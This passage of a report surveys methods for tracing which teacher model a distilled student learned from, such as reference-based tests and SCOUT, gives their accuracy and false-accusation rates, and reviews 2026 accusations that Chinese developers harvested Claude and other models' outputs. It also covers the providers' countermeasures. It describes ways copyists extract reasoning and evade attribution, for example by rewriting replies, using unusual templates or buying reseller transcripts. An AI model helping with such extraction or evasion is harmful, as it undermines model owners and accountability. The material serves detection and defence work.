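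The researchers also tested seven public models whose makers say they trained them on R1's answers: six from DeepSeek itself, and s1.1-32B. With ten candidate teachers, including Claude models and OpenAI's o1, the method chose R1 for all seven. When the researchers left out R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method chose R1 for none of them. These students had learned from the full reasoning, so the test text no longer resembled their training text. Many commercial services hide their models' reasoning, but a copyist who sees only final answers will train on those, and the owner can test with the same kind of text. Results from the controlled students of Llama-3.3, which writes no separate reasoning, suggest that identification can still work in that case, although the signal was weaker.

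The method needs the suspect's token probabilities, which a closed service may not provide. It also assumes that the suspect had one teacher and that distillation was the last stage of training. The checkpoint must be similar enough to the suspect. Using a checkpoint without instruction training reduced accuracy from 100% to zero for students built on an instruction-trained Llama model with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher. Unusual instructions can also hide the teacher's identity. When Llama-3.3 followed a special template for its solutions, the method identified it in only two of four students. Giving the candidates a few of the student's answers to imitate raised this to three.

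### Naming a teacher and showing that there was one

In all of these identification tests, the true teacher was among the candidates and only had to rank first. Anything that affects every candidate equally, such as a difficult question or a general improvement in mathematics, doesn't change the ranking. But some candidate will rank first even if the model wasn't distilled from any teacher. To show that a teacher was used at all, a verifier has to decide how large a lead is too large to be explained by chance and ordinary resemblance.

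No single threshold for the best candidate's lead over the second best reliably showed whether the true teacher was on the list. Rawat and colleagues tested this with the true teacher on the list in half the cases. The threshold that worked best for their own students classified 65 of 76 cases correctly, but only 15 of 28 cases with the public models, which is close to chance. The size of the lead depends heavily on the teacher. Teachers that write out long reasoning left a strong signal, while Llama-3.3 left one so faint that a stricter test detected it in only one of seven students.

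That stricter test requires a statistically significant lead over the threshold on both question collections, with the same candidate winning on both. It detected the teacher of 13 of the 19 controlled students. When the true teacher was missing from the list, the test produced no false accusations across the 19 cases if the threshold had been set partly on other students of that teacher, and five if it had not. An accuser who investigates a new teacher is in the second situation. For each of the seven public models, the threshold was set on the other six. The test detected R1 as the teacher of six of the seven and produced no false accusations, but all seven have the same teacher.

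A statistically significant lead is not enough to identify a teacher, because with around 200 questions even a trivial lead can be significant, including for models that nobody distilled. Rawat and colleagues saw this in a separate test for o1, which uses an unusual number of special characters. They prepared two versions of o1's answers, one with these characters and one with plain codes instead, and measured how much more the suspect model had improved on the original version than on the coded one. The gap was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students of o1 and at most 0.037 for nine control models. Three of the nine controls still had a gap significantly above zero, so the size of the gap was more informative than its p-value.

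### Attribution from text alone

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that uses only text that the suspect and the candidate teachers generate now. SCOUT replaces each word with a part-of-speech tag and counts sequences of three to five tags. The counts capture patterns such as Llama-3.3's step headings and Qwen3-8B's frequent use of "let me". SCOUT averages the counts into a profile for each candidate, drops the 15% of sequences that differ least between candidates, and measures how far the suspect's answers are from each profile.

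Some candidates write in a style close to everyone's, so the raw distances are misleading. SCOUT therefore compares the suspect's average distance from candidate k with the average distance of the other candidates from k:

$$Z_k = \frac{\bar d(\text{suspect}, k) - \bar d(\text{other candidates}, k)}{\sigma_k}$$

where σₖ is the spread of the other candidates' distances. The candidate with the lowest Z is the likeliest teacher. SCOUT abstains if the gap between the lowest and the second-lowest Z is below a threshold. With scores of −2.0, −0.4 and 0.3, for example, the gap is 1.6, so SCOUT would name the first candidate at a threshold of 1 and abstain at a threshold of 2. An abstention doesn't clear the suspect, because the teacher may be missing from the list or later training may have hidden its influence.

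Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other developers had made by further training two of DeepSeek's distilled models. In ten cases this training used no new text from R1. SCOUT correctly identified R1 among ten candidates for all twelve models, on two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of conversation prompts. The reference-based method also succeeded on mathematics when it was given the checkpoint from before the distillation, but it identified R1 for none of the twelve models on one set of conversation prompts and for four on the other.

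This is good evidence that a teacher's style can survive later training, but all twelve models share one teacher and descend from only two distilled parents. SCOUT also could not abstain in this test. Jang and colleagues count it as a success that SCOUT didn't pick R1 for the two base models from before the distillation, but it had to pick another candidate for each.

They tested abstention only on students they had just distilled themselves, 19 on mathematics and 19 on conversation. They also ran the reference-based method on these students, and it did worse than Rawat and colleagues had reported:

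| Method and test | Teachers detected | False accusations, familiar teacher | False accusations, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based, Rawat and colleagues, mathematics | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Reference-based, Jang and colleagues, mathematics | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Reference-based, Jang and colleagues, conversation | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| SCOUT, mathematics | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
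| SCOUT, conversation | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

A teacher is "familiar" if its other students were used to set the threshold. Every false accusation occurred when the true teacher was missing from the list.

SCOUT's record is much better, but it depends on the share of patterns dropped. At 10% or 15%, there were no false accusations. At 25%, on the mathematics students, there were 13 false accusations out of 19 with familiar teachers and 19 out of 19 with new ones, while detection stayed at 18 of 19. At 50%, there were none on mathematics but a few on conversation. Jang and colleagues describe 10% to 15% as a stable region, but an auditor working with other candidates couldn't be sure that it was safe.

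Zero false accusations among 38 students is also compatible with a true rate of almost 8%, even if we treat the students as independent. Most of the models an auditor examines may not have learned from a listed teacher. Suppose that 10 of 100 did. At the rates Rawat and colleagues found for new teachers, the reference-based test would produce about 7 correct accusations and 24 false ones. SCOUT would produce about 9 correct accusations and, at a false-positive rate of 8%, about 7 false ones.

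Each model in these tests was a student distilled from a teacher that the researchers had left off the list of candidates, so the tests do not measure the false-positive rate for independently developed models. Measuring that rate would require a collection of such models, and it is hard to find recent ones that have certainly not learned from another model's text.

### Image models and multimodal models

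Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, consider a verifier who has the student's weights but can only query the candidate teachers. For image classifiers, they train a generator to produce images that the student classifies confidently, then check which teacher's class probabilities on those images are closest to the student's. They tested this on students they had distilled themselves, using 100 generated images. The method identified the right teacher in 87% of cases on CIFAR-10, where there were four candidates, and in 75% on ImageNet, where there were three.

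The method works less well if the student learned mainly from correct labels. When the teacher's outputs had less than half the weight in training, the student could be as far from its teacher as from an independent model of the same architecture. This is reassuring for honest developers who use a teacher only a little, but a copyist with some correct labels can also become harder to detect.

Shi and colleagues also tested ten public text-to-image models with documented teachers. With 50 or more images, their method always picked the right teacher from three candidates. They then paired each student with its true teacher and with two wrong ones, and tested whether the method could tell if each pair was linked. At a significance level of 5%, accuracy was 86% with 50 images and 80% with 100, while always answering "no" would have scored 67%. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the method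 wrongly linked about 13% of the false pairs with 50 images and about 25% with 100. This error rate rose with more data probably because the test checks whether two models' outputs are statistically independent. Two image generators can fail that test because their outputs are similar, even if neither taught the other, and more data makes the similarity easier to detect.

For models that answer questions about images, Huang and colleagues reverse the direction of the reference-based test. The suspect generates answers, and the verifier measures how confidently the alleged teacher predicts them, compared with how confidently it predicts answers from four unrelated models. This suits an owner investigating a competitor's closed model, because the test needs only text from the suspect and token probabilities from the owner's model. The comparison with unrelated models is important. When Rawat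 and colleagues scored students' answers under each candidate teacher without this comparison, they identified at most a third of Qwen3-8B's students and none of GPT-OSS-120B's.

Huang and colleagues trained 64 students from combinations of four teachers, four datasets and four smaller models, so they knew every student's teacher. Their test reached an AUC of 0.85 with 200 questions, which cost about $0.57 to put to the suspect. But when they limited false positives to 1%, it detected only 33% of the students. The detection rate fell to 10% when they changed how the suspect samples its words, and to 12% when they added a system prompt. The questions also have to resemble those the copier used, which an owner may not know.

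### Entangled lineages

Candidate teachers may have learned from one another. When Rawat and colleagues applied their method to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview (an earlier reasoning model from the Qwen developers) ranked highest. This may be because GPT-OSS and R1 both learned from OpenAI's o1, rather than because OpenAI distilled its competitors' models. Both o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top when the researchers tested R1. For GPT-OSS, o1 ranked low, possibly because outsiders see only a summary of its reasoning. Rawat and colleagues regard these results as preliminary.

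Release dates can rule out some explanations. R1 also ranked first for QwQ-32B, measured against QwQ-32B-Preview. The preview appeared in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. This order is consistent with QwQ-32B having learned from R1, but it doesn't exclude a common source.

The teacher is also harder to identify when the candidates are closely related. Jang and colleagues found that adding sibling models to the candidate list sharply reduced SCOUT's ability to identify the exact teacher. Siblings are similarly hard to tell apart by internal fingerprints. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, from different developers, both contain the language model Qwen3-8B. One established fingerprint gave them a similarity of 0.97, although neither derives from the other.

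The reference-based test and SCOUT could both fail to identify any teacher when a student has several. Each requires the best candidate to score well ahead of the second best, but if a student learned equally from two listed teachers, both would score well and the gap between them would be small. The student may still show traces of both teachers. Jang and colleagues, who knew which teachers to look for, found that Dream-7B, a language model whose training data included answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved closer to both in style and stayed closer after further training. If one model writes the answers and another rewrites them before training, it isn't known which of the two a test would identify.

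As with planted watermarks, a model can pick up traces of another model from text that model wrote on public web pages, even if its developer never queried that model. A newer checkpoint trained on newer pages could predict a popular model's text better than its predecessor does. None of these studies measures how often such exposure leads to a false accusation. The reference-based method is sensitive enough to identify a teacher after a student trains on just 32 of its answers, but those answers were the student's only additional training. The same amount of text scattered through a web-scale dataset would probably have much less effect.

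The earlier checkpoint is often missing, and using the wrong one can hide the link. When Jang and colleagues compared the twelve descendants with their already distilled parents, the reference-based method identified R1 as the teacher of only three on each set of mathematics questions, because the comparison measured only what changed after the distillation. For GPT-OSS-120B, Rawat and colleagues had no suitable predecessor and used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. Language models changed in so many ways between the two that an improvement in predicting R1's text is weak evidence that GPT-OSS learned from it.

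## Reported distillation of commercial models and what the evidence links

The researchers who tested for a teacher could check their results, because they had distilled the students themselves or used models whose makers named the teacher. Companies that accuse a competitor usually have no such confirmation. In the public accusations of 2026, they relied mainly on their own records of who had queried their models. With those records, a company can show that someone collected its model's answers. To link a particular released model to the source model, it also has to show that the answers were used to train the released model, which takes testimony, documents or a test of that model.

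### Traffic traced to three companies

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. According to its statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's reply. The statement attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

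Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and the company redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If these descriptions are accurate, they are good evidence of who sent the requests. Outsiders can't check them because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as an argument for export controls on chips.

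The evidence that the replies were meant for training is less direct. Anthropic points to the pattern of the requests, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Someone comparing commercial models might also send repetitive prompts, but would hardly need 13 million replies. DeepSeek's much smaller number is easier to explain as comparison, but its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful mainly as training material.

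In some of its requests, DeepSeek had Claude score answers so that the scores could guide another model's training. *Radioactive Feedback* showed that a student can pick up a planted mark from scores alone. But a student trained only on scores isn't trained on its teacher's text, so a test for the teacher's writing style would probably find little.

MiniMax's case comes closest to linking a model to its source. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow events from data collection to launch. But Anthropic's statement doesn't name the model or report a test of it. A provider in this position sees the requests and later the released model, and has to infer the training in between.

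### Claims about particular models

In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation in a memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the most detailed government claims on September 8, in their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

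Unlike Anthropic's February statement, the advisory claims to link specific student models to specific teachers. It alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data from twelve American models. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot give no logs, documents or test results to support these claims, so readers have to rely on the agencies' word.

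The dates in the list for DeepSeek also conflict. The advisory names GPT-5 as a teacher of V3 and R1, but R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. It also names Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, although it dates the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released later, but the original R1 can't have been distilled from GPT-5. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so training on its answers would create a link without any unauthorised access.

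Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published a longer account in its threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It covers seven Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic reports about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Extracted reasoning from saved exchanges to train its models |
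| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Collected exchanges for training in a similar way |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Used Claude to clean and grade training data |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Prepared data for future models |
| SenseTime | No figure | Not given | Bought transcripts and used Claude to launch training runs |
| MiniMax | No figure | Not given | Ran a resale service, apparently to collect exchanges |

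The totals can't be used to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. Moonshot's total is higher than DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges per day and Moonshot about 250,000. Some of the exchanges also served purposes other than distillation. Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude and showed them the replies. It certainly saved some of that traffic, but may not have saved all of it.

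The entry for Alibaba is the only one that names released models as students. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows which versions of Qwen were trained on the transcripts. It may have seen this in Alibaba's own requests, since Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems, but the report includes no such requests and no test of a Qwen model. Anthropic could see SenseTime's training itself, because SenseTime had Claude write the distillation software and start and monitor the runs. Records of that work could be strong evidence of derivation if Anthropic published them, but the report doesn't name the resulting model.

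It isn't clear which teacher model a test of Zhipu's GLM 5.3 should identify. According to Anthropic, Zhipu collected solutions to security problems from another American company's model before releasing GLM 5.3, and used Claude mainly to grade them. If Zhipu trained GLM 5.3 on those solutions, its main link would be to the other company's model.

The two September documents don't fully support each other. The agencies allege that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic discusses Fable only in connection with Zhipu, which it says gave up on that model. The agencies may have had other sources, or Moonshot may have obtained Fable's replies from someone else's account. Still, Anthropic's document doesn't corroborate the advisory's claim about Kimi K3, although one would most expect corroboration from the company whose model was allegedly copied.

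### Services that return another model's answers

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, while the customers believed they were using Kimi. It alleges that DeepSeek did the same with selected requests from users of certain coding tools. If so, a black-box test of either company's service could have received responses from Claude instead of the model being tested.

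A verifier who queried such a service might receive Claude's own answers. Every test for inherited habits would then show a strong link, even if the company's own model had learned nothing from Claude. The definition of linkability assumes that the verifier is querying the suspect model, which depends on the operator when the model is behind a commercial service. If the suspect's weights are public, the verifier can avoid this problem by running the model independently.

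### Denials and doubts about the effect

The Chinese government rejected the accusations. Its Ministry of Commerce first responded to claims about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and described distillation as widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. After the September advisory, the ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly (Associated Press, 2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

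Someone can consistently deny a particular act of distillation and defend the practice in general. Anthropic acknowledges that American companies distil their own models. It objects to training on its models' answers without permission, through accounts obtained by fraud. But permission from the teacher's owner doesn't affect whether a link exists, so the defence that everyone distils doesn't rebut a claim about one model's origin.

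A developer can answer with an outright denial, but outsiders can't verify the denial any more easily than the accusation. To clear its name, the developer could let an independent auditor examine its training data and earlier checkpoints. The checkpoints would also provide the reference that the reference-based test needs and accusers often lack.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports both views. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February statement,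 treats the size of the benefit as the core question.

Benchmark scores can't settle this. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, shows the best Chinese model about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap was about 3 points in January 2025 and about 9 that November, so it widened during much of the period in which the advisory alleges large-scale distillation. This makes it less plausible that Chinese models simply caught up by copying, but it doesn't refute the official's view, because the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP cautions that the narrowing doesn't establish its cause, and that the counts of exchanges are allegations by the provider.

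A model can also be linked to a source model without having gained much from it. Evidence that distillation contributed little to Kimi's performance would weaken the case that the distillation harmed American companies, but would not show that Kimi had learned nothing from Claude.

### Papers that name the teacher

The clearest public evidence that Chinese developers trained models on American ones comes from their own research papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and AsiaOne carried the results in November 2026. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe in a November 2024 paper how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them.

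In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refining and scoring the responses, and training smaller Qwen models on them. A third paper, from February 2026, involved the university and the delivery company Meituan. It describes using plans written by GPT-4o to train a smaller model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems. None of the three organisations responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

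These papers are direct evidence of a link, because the people who did the training name the teacher, the student and the data. Alibaba's paper also contradicts the Ministry of Commerce's denial if the ministry meant that no Chinese company had ever trained on an American model's output. But it concerns OpenAI's models and smaller versions of Qwen, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's claim that Qwen 3.5 to 3.7 were trained on Claude's transcripts. The university's model is its own derivative of Qwen, not an Alibaba release.

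Models with this kind of documentation would also help check attribution tests. All seven public students in the reference-based experiments had learned from R1. Documented students of closed models such as o1 would show whether the methods work for teachers whose owners allege distillation.

### Transcripts from third parties

Access records are least informative when the company that trains the derived model didn't query the source itself. Anthropic reports that some services that resell access to Claude save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. SenseTime allegedly bought such conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes purchased conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks.

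A provider's records of these exchanges identify the reseller, or a customer who wanted help with an ordinary programming task. The requests need not look like distillation, because the person who wrote them wasn't trying to distill the model. A company could therefore train on a large amount of Claude's text without appearing in Anthropic's logs, so its absence from them doesn't show that its models are independent of Claude.

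Shared accounts can also cause requests to be attributed to the wrong company. One network in the February statement had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba in the September report also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic may have separated these requests correctly, but the exchange total for any one company depends on how well it did so. SCSP also warns that using a relay doesn't prove that a customer is distilling.

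A student model trained on Claude's answers derives from Claude even if its developer bought the transcripts from someone else, and a test of the student should work just as well. But the purchase makes responsibility uncertain, because the buyer may never have accepted Anthropic's terms of use or may not have known which model wrote the text. A watermark with a separate key for each account wouldn't settle this, because it would identify the account that received the text, not the company that trained on it.

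### Combining records with a test

Access records are still valuable to someone who tests a model. They suggest which suspects to examine and what questions to ask, which matters because several tests work poorly when their questions differ from the copyist's. They also affect how much a positive result means. At the rates that Rawat and colleagues found for unfamiliar teachers, a positive result from the reference-based test raises the probability of a link as follows:

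| Probability before the test | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 80% | 91% |

The first row resembles a search through many models with no reason to suspect any of them. The other rows might apply to a company whose staff had sent millions of requests. The test multiplies the odds by 2.6 in every row, so most of the confidence in the last row comes from the records. An accuser who presents such a result as independent proof would be overstating it.

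A provider could get much stronger evidence by preparing while the copying is under way. For some requests from suspected accounts, it could generate two replies, send one chosen at random and keep the other private. If a model never trained on the sent replies, they should be more predictable to it than the private ones in about half of the pairs. Without a link, the sent reply would be very unlikely to be the more predictable one in as many as 5,200 of 10,000 pairs. The random choice makes reference models unnecessary, and the private replies control for everything else that makes Claude's text predictable. The test requires the suspect model's token probabilities, and copyists could weaken it by rewriting the replies. Neither of Anthropic's two reports describes such a test.

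In the advisory, the agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their models' replies when they suspect distillation. The stated aim is to make the replies less useful to the copyist, but the alterations could also serve as a watermark if the provider kept a record of them.

### Reducing what copyists collect

In October 2026 Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Its post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), defines such attacks as covert, large-scale campaigns to replicate a model's capabilities without its developer's permission. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as counting "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", so the estimate covers only the text in which Claude works through a problem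 before it answers.

That text is especially useful to a copyist. In Anthropic's own experiment, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. These figures come from 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language account of the October post, which describes three layers of defence:

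- Restrictions on access to reasoning. New accounts can no longer edit the conversation that precedes it, and older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- Classifiers that detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%.
- Costs for repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that certain safeguards block.

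Anthropic has since extended the first of these restrictions to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. Anthropic says these measures cost it meaningful revenue, because distillers had been paying for trillions of tokens. The measures also inconvenience legitimate developers, some of whom had to change their software.

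The estimate can cover only extraction that Anthropic recognises. If some copyists switched to methods it doesn't detect, or bought more transcripts from resellers, measured extraction would fall more than actual extraction. Even after such a large reduction, between 1.5 and 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would remain if the same percentages applied, and the experiments on language models found detectable traces after training on far fewer replies.

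These defences act before a copy exists, whereas a linkability test examines a model after training. Blocking future requests doesn't help identify models that have already learned from Claude. The defences could also make later copies harder to recognise. In the attribution experiments, teachers that wrote out long reasoning left the strongest traces, so a student trained only on summaries and final answers may pick up less of its teacher's style. That trade-off is reasonable for a provider that mainly wants to stop copying, but a weaker test result wouldn't prove that the defences had worked.

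### Delays and sanctions

A later report, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), suggests that the defences affected a model's development. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but had not done so by November 26, and a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If true, this implies that Z.AI had counted on answers from other companies' models to train its own. Unlike the access records, this is testimony about training, but it comes from one anonymous source and concerns an unreleased model. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

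The US government has acted against Chinese developers on grounds that don't require proof of derivation. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres, whether or not they have distilled anything. Earlier in the year, the government nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for its alleged contribution to China's military and intelligence services, as Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on that list over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.
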